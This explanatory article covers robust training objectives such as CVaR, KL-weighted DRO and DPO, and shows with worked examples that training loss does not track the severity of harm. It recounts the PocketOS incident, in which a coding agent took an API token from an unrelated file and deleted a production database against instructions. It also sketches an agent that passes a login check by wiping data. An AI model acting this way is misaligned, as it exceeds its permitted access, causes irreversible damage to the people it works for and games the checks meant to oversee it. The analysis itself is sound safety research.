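# Mismatch between training loss and harm severity in robust objectives

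## Loss, robust objectives and severity

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters to reduce the training loss, which measures how badly the model does on each training example. Ordinary training reduces the average loss. A robust objective gives extra weight to the worst examples, so that good results on common cases cannot make up for failures on rare ones. In these methods, the worst examples are those with the highest loss. For a language model, a high loss means that the model gave the desired answer a low probability, or that the model's own answer received a low score. Neither quantity measures the damage that a wrong answer would do. This matters most when other software carries out what the model writes. For example, a model may give 95% of its probability to a safe command and the remaining 5% to one that deletes a company's live database. The loss on that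 example is close to zero, so a robust objective gives it very little weight, even though few mistakes would do the company more harm.

### Training loss

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training compares those probabilities with the token that the training text contains at that point, the target. The *cross-entropy* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target:

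$$\ell_t(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for the prompt, y_t for the target token and y_{<t} for the tokens before it. The loss is 0 when the target has probability 1, 0.69 at probability 0.5 and 4.6 at probability 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the cross-entropy of the answer is the sum of its token losses. Many training programs then divide by the number of tokens to get a mean.

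*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is training that minimises the plain average of the losses over N examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) gives each of the N training examples a weight of 1/N in the loss. Hu, Niu and colleagues explain in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018) that ERM assumes the data a model is used on follow the same distribution as its training data.

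After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further using other forms of loss. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes three. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, the loss is the cross-entropy of the example answer. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the loss is based on the model's implied probability that the preferred answer beats the rejected one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, a reward function scores it, and the loss is the negative of the reward.

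Of the three signals, only the reward could directly reflect damage, because its designer chooses what it scores, but it is not guaranteed to do so. If every failed task receives a reward of zero, a typing error and a wiped disk score the same, and a robust method that works on rewards ranks them equally.

### From the average to the worst case

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) replaces the average with a worst case over many possible data distributions:

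$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\ell(\theta; z)\right]$$

For fixed parameters, the inner part of the formula finds the distribution q under which the model's expected loss is highest (the supremum is, roughly, the maximum). The outer part finds the parameters that make this highest loss as low as possible. The inner part searches over the *uncertainty set* 𝒬, which usually contains all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. Hu and colleagues describe the two parts as a game between a learner and an adversary, where "adversary" is a name for the inner maximisation.

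The size of the set determines how far the result departs from ordinary training. If the set contains only the training distribution, the objective is ERM. If the set is unrestricted, the worst case is a single data point, as Oren, Sagawa and colleagues note in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019). Most methods fall between these extremes and measure distance with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that compare the probabilities two distributions give to the same events. Under such a measure, q cannot give probability to anything that has zero probability under the training distribution. On a finite dataset, the inner problem is therefore to choose nonnegative weights that sum to one for the N existing examples, so an accident that is absent from the data gets no weight, whatever limit is placed on the divergence.

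Two choices of uncertainty set give simple formulas for the weights. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure of risk from finance, limits how much weight any single example may have. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write it for N examples as

$$\max_{q}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha N}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i = 1$$

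The sum is largest when the example with the highest loss gets the full permitted weight, then the next highest, and so on until the weights add up to one. With 100 examples and α = 0.1, the ten highest losses get a weight of 0.1 each and the other ninety get zero. CVaR is the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. Setting α = 1 recovers ERM, and α = 1/N puts all the weight on the example with the highest loss.

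The same quantity has a second form, convenient for computation, which minimises over a threshold η:

$$\min_{\eta}\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0)$$

The best threshold is the loss that separates the worst fraction of examples from the rest, and examples with losses below it contribute nothing to the parameter update. A program can apply this rule to each small batch of examples. Levy and colleagues found in their image-classification experiments that the resulting error became negligible even with batches of ten.

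When the signal is a reward, the worst outcomes are in the lower tail, so *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines CVaR as the average over the lowest fraction α of outcomes.

The other common choice uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an f-divergence that is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. In place of a cap on each weight, the objective charges a price τ for moving away from equal weights:

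$$\max_{q}\; \left\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell_i \;-\; \tau \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log(N q_i) \right\}$$

At the maximum, shifting a little weight from one example to another can bring no gain, so ℓ_i − τ log(Nq_i) must have the same value for every example. Solving for q_i gives

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\ell_j/\tau)}$$

The parameter τ is also known as the temperature. Each additional τ of loss multiplies an example's weight by about 2.7. At τ = 1, an example whose loss is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the weight. Low-loss examples can have very small weights but never exactly zero, whereas CVaR gives most examples zero weight.

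Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, study the same weights with a "tilt" t in place of 1/τ. A tilt of zero gives ERM, and a very large tilt makes the objective approach the maximum loss. For a class of models that includes linear and logistic regression, they prove that raising a positive tilt never increases the trained model's highest loss and never lowers its average loss.

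Some methods fix the size of the uncertainty set and let the temperature follow from it. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) does this for stretches of text within an answer and solves for the temperature again at each update. The weights are still exponential in the loss. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves this for preference data, and the code for *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) uses weights proportional to exp((loss − batch mean) / temperature). The batch mean cancels when the weights are normalized to sum to one.

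In all these formulas, the loss is the only property of an example that affects its weight. Under the KL rule, two examples with equal losses get equal weights, regardless of how much harm an error on either would cause.

Not all objectives called "robust" give more weight to high-loss examples. Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO, is also called "distributionally robust", but as *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, its weights rise with the probability that the model already gives to the recorded preference. It is meant to reduce the influence of pairs that may be mislabelled, so it favours *low*-loss examples. Li and colleagues get a similar effect from a negative tilt. The robust objectives discussed here are those that shift weight towards high-loss data.

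### What robust objectives are for

DRO is meant to prepare a model for data that differ from its training data, and loss is a sensible measure for that purpose. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of speech recognition, which works well on average but badly for speakers with minority accents. DRO doesn't require knowing which group each speaker belongs to or what mix of speakers the system will meet. If the future distribution lies inside the uncertainty set, the model's expected loss on it cannot, by the definition of a maximum, exceed the worst-case value that training has minimised. This guarantee covers only loss, and it no longer applies if the future data fall outside the set.

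Oren and colleagues showed the need for a robust objective in language modelling. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the mean cross-entropy per token, where lower is better. A model trained only on Yelp reviews reached a perplexity of 32 on reviews. When reviews made up only 10% of the training text and newswire the rest, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. Training on the same mixture with a version of CVaR that works on topics instead of single sentences lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points.

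More recent results are fairly good but uneven. Jin and colleagues tested two versions of their method, one built on the KL divergence and one on another f-divergence. They report that the method scored 4.4 percentage points higher than the same training without DRO on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. On programming tests, the KL version scored 2.7 points higher than that baseline on LiveCodeBench but 2.4 points lower on HumanEval.

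Safety researchers have also applied KL weights to adversarial training, which perturbs harmful requests to draw out a bad response and then trains the model to give the desired response anyway. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 44.1% of the time on average under an existing method and 20.6% with KL weights. The test used only 40 harmful requests, and on another model one variant stopped every attack but its score on harmless questions dropped to 65%.

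High loss was a fair guide to danger in that experiment because the researchers had selected for harm before the weighting began. Every example that the method reweighted paired a harmful request with a desired and an undesired response, so a high loss meant that the model was close to giving the undesired one. In a mixed training set with both poems and shell commands, high loss does not necessarily indicate danger.

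Hu and colleagues raise a different doubt, about whether DRO achieves even its stated aim. A classifier in use is judged by its error rate, which is the average loss when each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0. They prove that with this loss, and an uncertainty set built from an f-divergence, lowering the worst-case risk is essentially the same task as lowering the ordinary error rate. The worst-case distribution shifts weight from correct answers to mistakes, and because all mistakes have the same loss, the worst-case risk depends only on how many there are. Their remedy is to add assumptions about how the data may shift. The theorem also bears on severity, because when all mistakes have the same loss, reweighting by loss cannot distinguish a grave mistake from a trivial one.

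### Severity and expected harm

*Severity* is the amount of damage an output does if the model produces it and a person or program acts on it. It depends on the output and its circumstances, but not on how probable the output is. Deleting a live database may do far more damage than deleting a scratch copy, even if the two commands differ by a single word.

*Expected harm* brings the two together. For a prompt x it is the sum over all possible outputs of probability times severity:

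$$H_\theta(x) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, s(x, y)$$

where s(x, y) is the severity of output y in response to x. Training can reduce expected harm by moving probability away from the severe outputs. It leaves the severities themselves as they were.

Risk regulation normally separates the likelihood of harm from its severity. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the two. Cross-entropy includes the probability of the target but has no term for severity.

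Loss also changes during training, whereas the severity of a harm, such as the damage from a deleted database, stays the same. Each model update changes the losses and can change which data is worst. Zang and colleagues tracked which of several data sources had the highest smoothed loss, or the lowest smoothed reward, and found that the worst source changed on average 41 times per thousand steps in supervised fine-tuning, 31 times in DPO and 20 times in reinforcement learning.

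Severity matters most for *tool calls*, which are outputs of a language model that a program executes, such as a shell command or a request to a web service. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform. According to the company's chief executive, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, an area for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). It had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and that the backups were also lost, though its summary is AI-generated and deserves some caution. The episode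 illustrates how severe one tool call can be, but it isn't evidence about the probability the model assigned to the command or the loss on any training example.

### A batch of four examples

A small batch of training examples makes the mismatch concrete.

- Example A is a chat answer with the wrong label: the text that the dataset gives as the target is a mistake, and the model finds it very improbable.
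- Example B is an unusual poem, a perfectly good target that few models would predict.
- Example C is a routine answer.
- Example D is a tool call. The model gives a probability of 0.95 to the safe command, which is the target, and 0.05 to a command that deletes a production database.

The severities below are invented for illustration. One unit is the harm of an ordinary wrong answer in a chat, the deletion counts as 1,000 units, and the target counts as harmless.

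| Example | Training loss | Probability of the target | Severity of a wrong output | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mislabelled chat answer | 4.0 | 0.018 | 1 | 0.98 |
| B: unusual poem | 2.0 | 0.135 | 1 | 0.86 |
| C: routine answer | 0.5 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.39 |
| D: tool call | 0.051 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 50 |

The probability of the target is exp(−loss). For A this is exp(−4.0), or about 0.018, which leaves 0.982 for all other outputs, so at severity 1 the expected harm is 0.98. The same calculation gives an expected harm of 0.86 for B and 0.39 for C. For D the loss is −log 0.95, or 0.051, and the expected harm is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. These figures assume that the system samples one output in proportion to the model's probabilities. In D, a system that always took the most probable command would run the safe one.

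Earlier work describes high-loss examples like A and B. Oren and colleagues found that CVaR over single sentences favours the hardest and most unusual ones. In a toy corpus of six sentences, it raised the probability of the one ungrammatical sentence. They also found that cross-entropy makes a robust objective favour topics that are inherently hard to predict, even when the model has nothing left to learn about them. The figure of 0.98 for A is, if anything, too high, because the target is wrong and many answers that differ from it may be right.

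D accounts for less than 1% of the total loss in the batch but about 96% of the expected harm. It has the lowest loss of the four, so an objective that puts more weight on higher losses gives D the least. D's severity is 1,000, but it would have the greatest expected harm of the four at any severity above about 20.

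## How a dangerous output can have a low loss

Example D combines a low loss with a high expected harm because the model gives most of the probability to the safe command and the rest to a destructive one. In other examples, the loss is low because one decisive word in a long answer has little effect on the average, or because the dangerous action is itself the training target. A preference loss can be equally low for a rude answer and a deadly one. The damage can also depend on facts about a computer system that are not in the text. Most confident factual errors do not belong with these cases, because a correct label gives them a high loss.

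### Probability outside the target

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives the target. Suppose the target is a command that lists the files in a folder, and the model gives it a probability of 0.95. The other 0.05 could be on a command that lists the same files in a different order, or on one that deletes the folder. The loss is 0.051 in both cases, as in example D.

Severity has no effect on the resulting update either. A language model computes a score for every token, the logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is

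$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

Here z_k is the logit of token k and p_k is its probability. The last term is 1 for the target token y and 0 for every other token. Each training step therefore pushes a wrong token's logit down in proportion to its probability. If the two wrong commands differ from the target in a single token, that token might have a probability of 0.049 in the harmless command and 0.001 in the deletion. The push on the harmless command's token is then 49 times as strong, although only the deletion does damage.

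A low loss still gives some protection when the target is harmless. All the other outputs together have a probability of 1 − exp(−ℓ), so if none of them has a severity above s_max, the expected harm satisfies

$$H \le \left(1 - e^{-\ell}\right) s_{\max}$$

A loss of 0.051 corresponds to a probability of 0.95 on the target, so if the worst output causes 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm can be as high as 50. To guarantee an expected harm below one unit, which is the harm of an ordinary wrong answer in a chat, the loss would have to be about 0.001, which corresponds to a probability of 0.999. Training keeps raising the target's probability, but the gradient on its logit shrinks from 0.05 in magnitude at a probability of 0.95 to 0.001 at 0.999.

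Small probabilities also add up when a system acts many times. If an agent sampled independently 20 times from the distribution that puts 0.05 on the deletion, the chance of at least one deletion would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### One decisive token in a long answer

Take an answer of 200 tokens in which 199 have a loss of 0.05 each and the remaining one decides whether the answer is safe. The decisive token might be "production" where "staging" was right, or a "not" that changes an instruction into its opposite. Researchers in air traffic control give the example of two clearances that differ by a single condition. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, that token's loss is 0.010 and the mean over the answer is

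$$\frac{199 \times 0.05 + 0.010}{200} = 0.0498$$

If the probability falls to 0.5, the token's loss rises to 0.693 and the mean becomes

$$\frac{199 \times 0.05 + 0.693}{200} = 0.0532$$

A model that samples its answers now gets the decisive token wrong half the time, but the mean loss has risen by only 0.0034. It would rise by the same amount if the probability of each of the other 199 tokens fell from 0.951 to 0.948. If the probability of the correct decisive token were 0.01, the model would almost certainly make the mistake, but the mean loss would be only 0.073. A harmless answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a higher mean loss, 0.105.

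Adding up the token losses instead of averaging them does not help much. The total rises from 9.96 to 10.64, which is the same increase of about 7%. Totals also grow with length, so a long harmless answer can easily have a higher loss than a short dangerous one. The dilution is milder for short outputs. For a ten-token tool call on its own, the same fall in one token's probability from 0.99 to 0.5 raises the mean loss from 0.046 to 0.114. But an agent often writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning before a call, and a mean over the whole output includes them.

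Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) met a similar problem in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* when measuring language models' certainty about short factual answers. The later tokens of an answer often had high probabilities whether or not the answer was right, so the researchers used only the probability of the answer's first token, which they found was a more reliable sign of uncertainty.

A method that weights each token separately avoids the dilution, because a loss of 0.693 stands out among losses of 0.05. But it cannot pick out a decisive token with a probability of 0.95, because that token's loss is 0.051, nearly the same as its neighbours'.

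### When the dangerous action is the target

If the target is a dangerous action, a low loss means the model has learned to produce it. Such targets can enter a dataset in ordinary ways. Engineers delete databases for good reasons, and a log of their work may contain the deletion command but not the checks that came before it. Transcripts of earlier agents may include accidents that nobody filtered out.

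Suppose the target is a deletion that would do 1,000 units of damage where the model will work, and all other outputs are harmless. The expected harm is then 1,000 times the probability of the target:

$$H = 1{,}000 \times e^{-\ell}$$

Before training on this example, the model might give the deletion a probability of 0.05, which makes the loss 3.0 and the expected harm 50. Once training has raised the probability to 0.95, the loss is 0.051 and the expected harm is 950. Every reduction in the loss on this example increases the expected harm. An engineer who looked for bad data by inspecting the examples with the highest losses could find this one early in training, but would probably miss it once the model had learned it.

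The same problem can occur in reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent's task is to repair a failed login, and the reward function checks only whether the login works afterwards. An agent that deleted the database and set up an empty one might pass the check. It would then get a reward of 1 and a loss of −1, the same as for a careful repair that left the data alone.

### Preference pairs

The usual way to turn an annotator's preference between two answers into a loss is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a reward, and the gap between the two rewards determines the probability that the preferred answer wins:

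$$P(\text{preferred wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$$

The pairwise preference loss is minus the logarithm of this probability:

$$\ell = \log\left(1 + e^{-\Delta}\right)$$

The loss is 0.693 when the reward gap is 0, 0.313 when it is 1 and 0.049 when it is 3. If one pair's rejected answer is rude to a customer and another's recommends a lethal dose of a medicine, both pairs have a loss of 0.049 when their reward gap is 3. The label records which answer was better but not how much damage the worse one would do.

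The updates also shrink as the gap grows. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap Δ has magnitude 1/(1 + exp(Δ)), which is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.047 at a gap of 3. If the model has not yet learned to separate the rude answer from the polite one, and so has a gap of 0 on that pair, the derivative there is more than ten times as large as it is for the medical pair at a gap of 3.

Severity could still enter the data indirectly, because annotators may agree more about serious mistakes. If many annotators compare the same two answers and 95% of them prefer the first, the loss averaged over their labels is lowest at a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. At 99.9% agreement, it is lowest at a gap of 6.9. But agreement measures how obvious a choice is. A subtle dosing error that could kill someone might divide the annotators, while nearly all of them would reject a pointless insult.

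In DPO, the gap comes from the language model itself. It compares the model in training, π_θ, with a fixed reference model, π_ref, which is usually the model before preference training:

$$\Delta = \beta\left[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\right], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one and β a scaling constant. The function g(y) is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer y above its value in the reference model. With β = 0.1, a gap of 3 requires g(y_w) to exceed g(y_l) by 30. Training can reach this difference just by making the preferred answer more probable, leaving the rejected answer as probable as it was in the reference model. If the preferred answer has 200 tokens, its log-probability needs to rise by an average of only 0.15 per token. The DPO loss on the medical pair can therefore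 be low even if the lethal advice has not become less likely.

### Damage that depends on the environment

All the losses above are functions of text, probabilities or rewards. The damage from a tool call also depends on the system that receives it: which data the command reaches, what permissions it has and whether anyone can undo it. The PocketOS incident shows how much these details can matter.

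Most of what is known about the incident comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane. His *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. When it encountered the credential mismatch in the staging environment, it searched for an API token, a string that authorises a program to send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send a single request to Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The request deleted a storage volume containing the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and Railway's interface asked for no confirmation.

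Two features of the hosting setup increased the damage. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes. Railway also kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they disappeared with the database. The newest backup that Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, car rental firms had customers at their counters but no record of the bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

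Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, covered the incident for Euronews and attributed the account to Crane. Railway confirmed the central facts but disputed part of the explanation. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens were available, including ones that work only within a single project or environment. Crane's token had access to his whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site, although the deletion made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard. Railway eventually recovered the database, as Crane confirmed in a message of 27 April reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their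 data* (2026).

The severity of the command also depended on how it was sent. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted earlier that month, on 13 April, and a Railway employee replies that deletions through the API are permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API as well, which made the same command less severe without changing its probability under the model.

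A calculation with the probabilities of example D and invented severities shows the effect on expected harm.

| System that receives the request | Training loss | Severity of the deletion request | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token has no permission to delete, so the request fails | 0.051 | 0 | 0 |
| The deletion takes effect after 48 hours and the owner can cancel it | 0.051 | 20 | 1 |
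| The deletion is immediate and removes the backups too | 0.051 | 1,000 | 50 |

A more detailed prompt could help a model distinguish these situations, but in this case even the token's owner did not know what actions the token allowed. An annotator who read only the transcript could easily have rated the request as harmless routine maintenance on a test system, which is a problem for any severity scale based on text alone.

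Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its reply, which said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This may be what happened, but the explanation is text the model generated afterwards and doesn't record the computation that produced the command. No one has published the probabilities that the model gave to the command's tokens, so the loss on the command is unknown. The command may have been either very probable or very improbable under the model.

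### Confident factual errors

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Training on correct labels penalises a confident hallucination more heavily than a hesitant one, because the loss is high when the model gives the label a low probability. If the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95, the correct answer can have at most 0.05, so the loss is at least 3.0. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.99, the loss is at least 4.6.

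A confident error can have a low loss if the label is wrong. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95 and the dataset has that same answer as the label, the loss is 0.051. Most of what a model writes in use has no label, so a confident error there doesn't produce a high loss either, because the cross-entropy against a correct answer can't be computed.

Finally, a method may use the model's own uncertainty instead of checking its answers against the truth. A common measure is entropy, which is low when the probability is concentrated on a few answers. A distribution with 0.95 on one answer and 0.05 on another has an entropy of 0.20, regardless of which answer is correct. The cross-entropy against the truth is 0.051 if the first answer is correct and 3.0 if the second is. Some reinforcement-learning methods that work without labels treat the model's most frequent answer as correct.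 If nine out of ten sampled answers contain the same error, such a method rewards the error.

Two studies from 2025 examined how often uncertainty fails as a substitute. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues excluded errors caused by ignorance by starting with trivia questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model could answer. A question qualified if the model's most probable answer and five randomly sampled answers were all correct. The researchers then asked it again after a short introduction, such as a request for help with a big school project or a deliberately misspelled passage about two students taking a test. They counted a wrong answer at this stage as a hallucination despite knowledge.

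They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. To separate "certain" from "uncertain", they chose the threshold that minimised the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which made the threshold stricter and lowered the count of certain errors.

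Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were above the threshold. For the base version of Mistral-7B, with the school-project introduction and certainty measured by first-token probability, the share was about 20% at a threshold of 0.5. For the instruction-trained version, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher. In one example, the instruction-trained model first named Scholastic as the publisher of a Harry Potter book, but after the school-project introduction it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99. The first-token loss against the label "Scholastic" would be at least 4.6, so training with that label would have penalized the error, while a check based on the model's certainty would have accepted the answer.

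These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. With the school-project introduction, the base Mistral model gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 correct ones on TriviaQA, after the researchers had removed doubtful cases. Errors were therefore 3.5% of the total, and high-certainty errors around 0.7%. The high-certainty errors recurred on the same questions under both introductions more often than chance would predict. For the instruction-trained Mistral model on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error under at least one introduction did so under both, compared with 8% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size.

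The introductions are an obvious weakness of this design because their spelling mistakes and talk of barely passing a test could themselves cause errors. *HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), used more natural prompts. The team wrote 56 prompts for its analysis of certainty, in seven groups that included ordinary requests for help and carefully worded instructions to be accurate. In a small test, human annotators rated the prompts as neutral. High-certainty errors made up 9% to 43% of the hallucinations despite knowledge, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. For the base Mistral model, the share was 17.6% on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions when certainty was measured by first-token probability, but 11.2% and 20.0% when it was measured by semantic entropy.

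Simhi and colleagues also tested whether the models had the knowledge that the first round of questions suggested. They added a vector to each model's internal activations that shifted them towards the pattern typical of correct answers. This can bring out knowledge the model already has but cannot supply missing facts. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions it had always got wrong. The difference supports their classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

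The follow-up study then compared methods for catching hallucinations. Methods that withhold an answer when the model is uncertain did well on hallucinations overall but much worse on the high-certainty ones. Classifiers that use the model's internal activations were more consistent, and increasing the share of high-certainty errors in their training data to 65% improved them slightly. Training such a classifier still requires correct labels showing which answers are wrong.

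Both studies used short trivia answers and models with at most 27 billion parameters, so their percentages cannot be applied to tool calls or to the larger models of 2026. Neither study rated the severity of the errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless points in the same direction. It re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two language models. In the paper, an answer counts as confident if its wording expresses no doubt, which is a different test from a high token probability. The detection methods flagged answers in which the model admitted uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors. Errors that persisted however the researchers rephrased the question were the hardest to detect.

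## What robust objectives do with low-loss harm

Robust objectives weight examples by loss, so a dangerous example with a low loss gets little weight. Example D, the tool call with a 5% chance of deleting a production database, accounts for 96% of the expected harm in the batch of four. Both KL weighting and CVaR give it less weight than ordinary training does.

### The weights for the batch

At a temperature of 1, the KL weight of an example is exp(ℓ) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ) over the batch. The exponentials are 54.6 for A, 7.39 for B, 1.65 for C and 1.05 for D, which add up to 64.7. D's weight is therefore 0.016, compared with 0.25 under ERM. CVaR over the worst quarter puts all the weight on A, the chat answer with the wrong label.

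| Example | Training loss | ERM weight | KL weight, τ = 1 | CVaR weight, worst half | CVaR weight, worst quarter | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mislabelled chat answer | 4.0 | 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.019 |
| B: unusual poem | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.114 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.017 |
| C: routine answer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.008 |
| D: tool call | 0.051 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 | 0.957 |

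Other settings help D only by moving the objective back towards ERM. A temperature of 10 gives D a weight of 0.21, and no temperature can give it more than 0.25, because D has the lowest loss. CVaR gives D no weight until α exceeds 0.75, and a weight of only 0.17 at α = 0.9.

These weights multiply gradients that are already larger for high-loss examples. If each target is a single token, the gradient on its logit has magnitude 0.982 for A and 0.05 for D. A's gradient is therefore about 20 times as large as D's under ERM, and about 1,000 times as large with KL weights.

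A small weight on D also means that a small drop in another loss can offset a large rise in D's. Suppose an update raised D's loss from 0.051 to 0.5. The probability of the safe command would fall to 0.607 and, if the rest went to the deletion, the expected harm would rise from 50 to 393. Under ERM, the other losses would have to fall by a total of 0.449 to offset this. Under the KL objective, a drop of 0.011 in A's loss would be enough, and a lower loss on A means that the model has learned more of a wrong answer. Under CVaR over the worst quarter, D's loss could rise to anything below 4.0 without changing the objective. A model with enough capacity may lower all four losses together, so training need not make this trade, but the objective does not discourage it.

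### Equal losses, equal weights

The pattern in the batch holds for every uncertainty set built from an f-divergence. Hu and colleagues prove that at least one set of maximising weights gives equal losses equal weights and never gives a higher loss a smaller weight.

The proof works by swapping weights. Suppose D had a weight of 0.4 and A a weight of 0.1. Swapping them doesn't change the sum of the weights. It doesn't change the divergence either, because the divergence applies the same function to every weight and adds up the results. But the weighted loss rises by 0.3 × (4.0 − 0.051), or 1.18, so the original weights were not optimal. If two examples have equal losses, replacing both weights with their average leaves the weighted loss unchanged and, because f is convex, cannot increase the divergence.

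Neither step uses severity, so a command whose only possible error is harmless gets the same weight as D if its loss is also 0.051. When several examples tie exactly at the threshold, CVaR can split the remaining weight among them in different ways and reach the same maximum. A program could break such ties by severity, but exact ties are rare when losses are real numbers.

### Robust classifiers and the ordinary error rate

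The theorem of Hu and colleagues on the error rate makes the consequences for severity precise. Let R(θ) be a classifier's error rate on the training distribution and R_adv(θ) its worst-case error rate over the uncertainty set. For any two parameter settings, if R_adv(θ₁) is below 1, then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2) \iff R(\theta_1) < R(\theta_2)$$

If a classifier has a worst-case error rate of 1, every classifier with a higher ordinary error rate also has a worst-case rate of 1. The theorem requires the 0–1 loss, which counts each mistake as 1, and an f-divergence set. It holds for any type of model, on a finite sample as well as on the full distribution.

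With the 0–1 loss, CVaR equals the error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose one agent makes nearly harmless mistakes in 2% of its decisions, and another deletes a database in 1% of them. At α = 0.1, their CVaR values are 0.2 and 0.1, so CVaR ranks the second agent as better. But with the severities used for the batch, the second agent's expected harm per decision is 10 units, compared with 0.02 for the first.

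Developers train with cross-entropy because the 0–1 loss gives no useful gradient, so Hu and colleagues also analyse substitute losses like it. They begin with an ideal case in which the model can represent any function, the training distribution is known exactly and f is differentiable. The loss must be symmetric across classes and classification-calibrated, which means that ordinary training in this ideal case would give the lowest possible error rate. Cross-entropy meets both conditions. Hu and colleagues prove that, with KL weights, the robust solution then predicts the same labels as the classifier with the lowest error rate, except on inputs of zero total probability. For other f-divergences, they prove agreement only on inputs that have positive weight under the worst-case distribution.

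The classifier with the lowest error rate outputs the most probable label for each input, which may not be the least harmful one. Suppose the right action is to restart a server in 60% of cases and to ask the operator first in the other 40%. A wrong restart causes 1,000 units of harm, and a needless question causes 1. Always restarting has the lower error rate but an expected harm of 400, compared with 0.6 for always asking.

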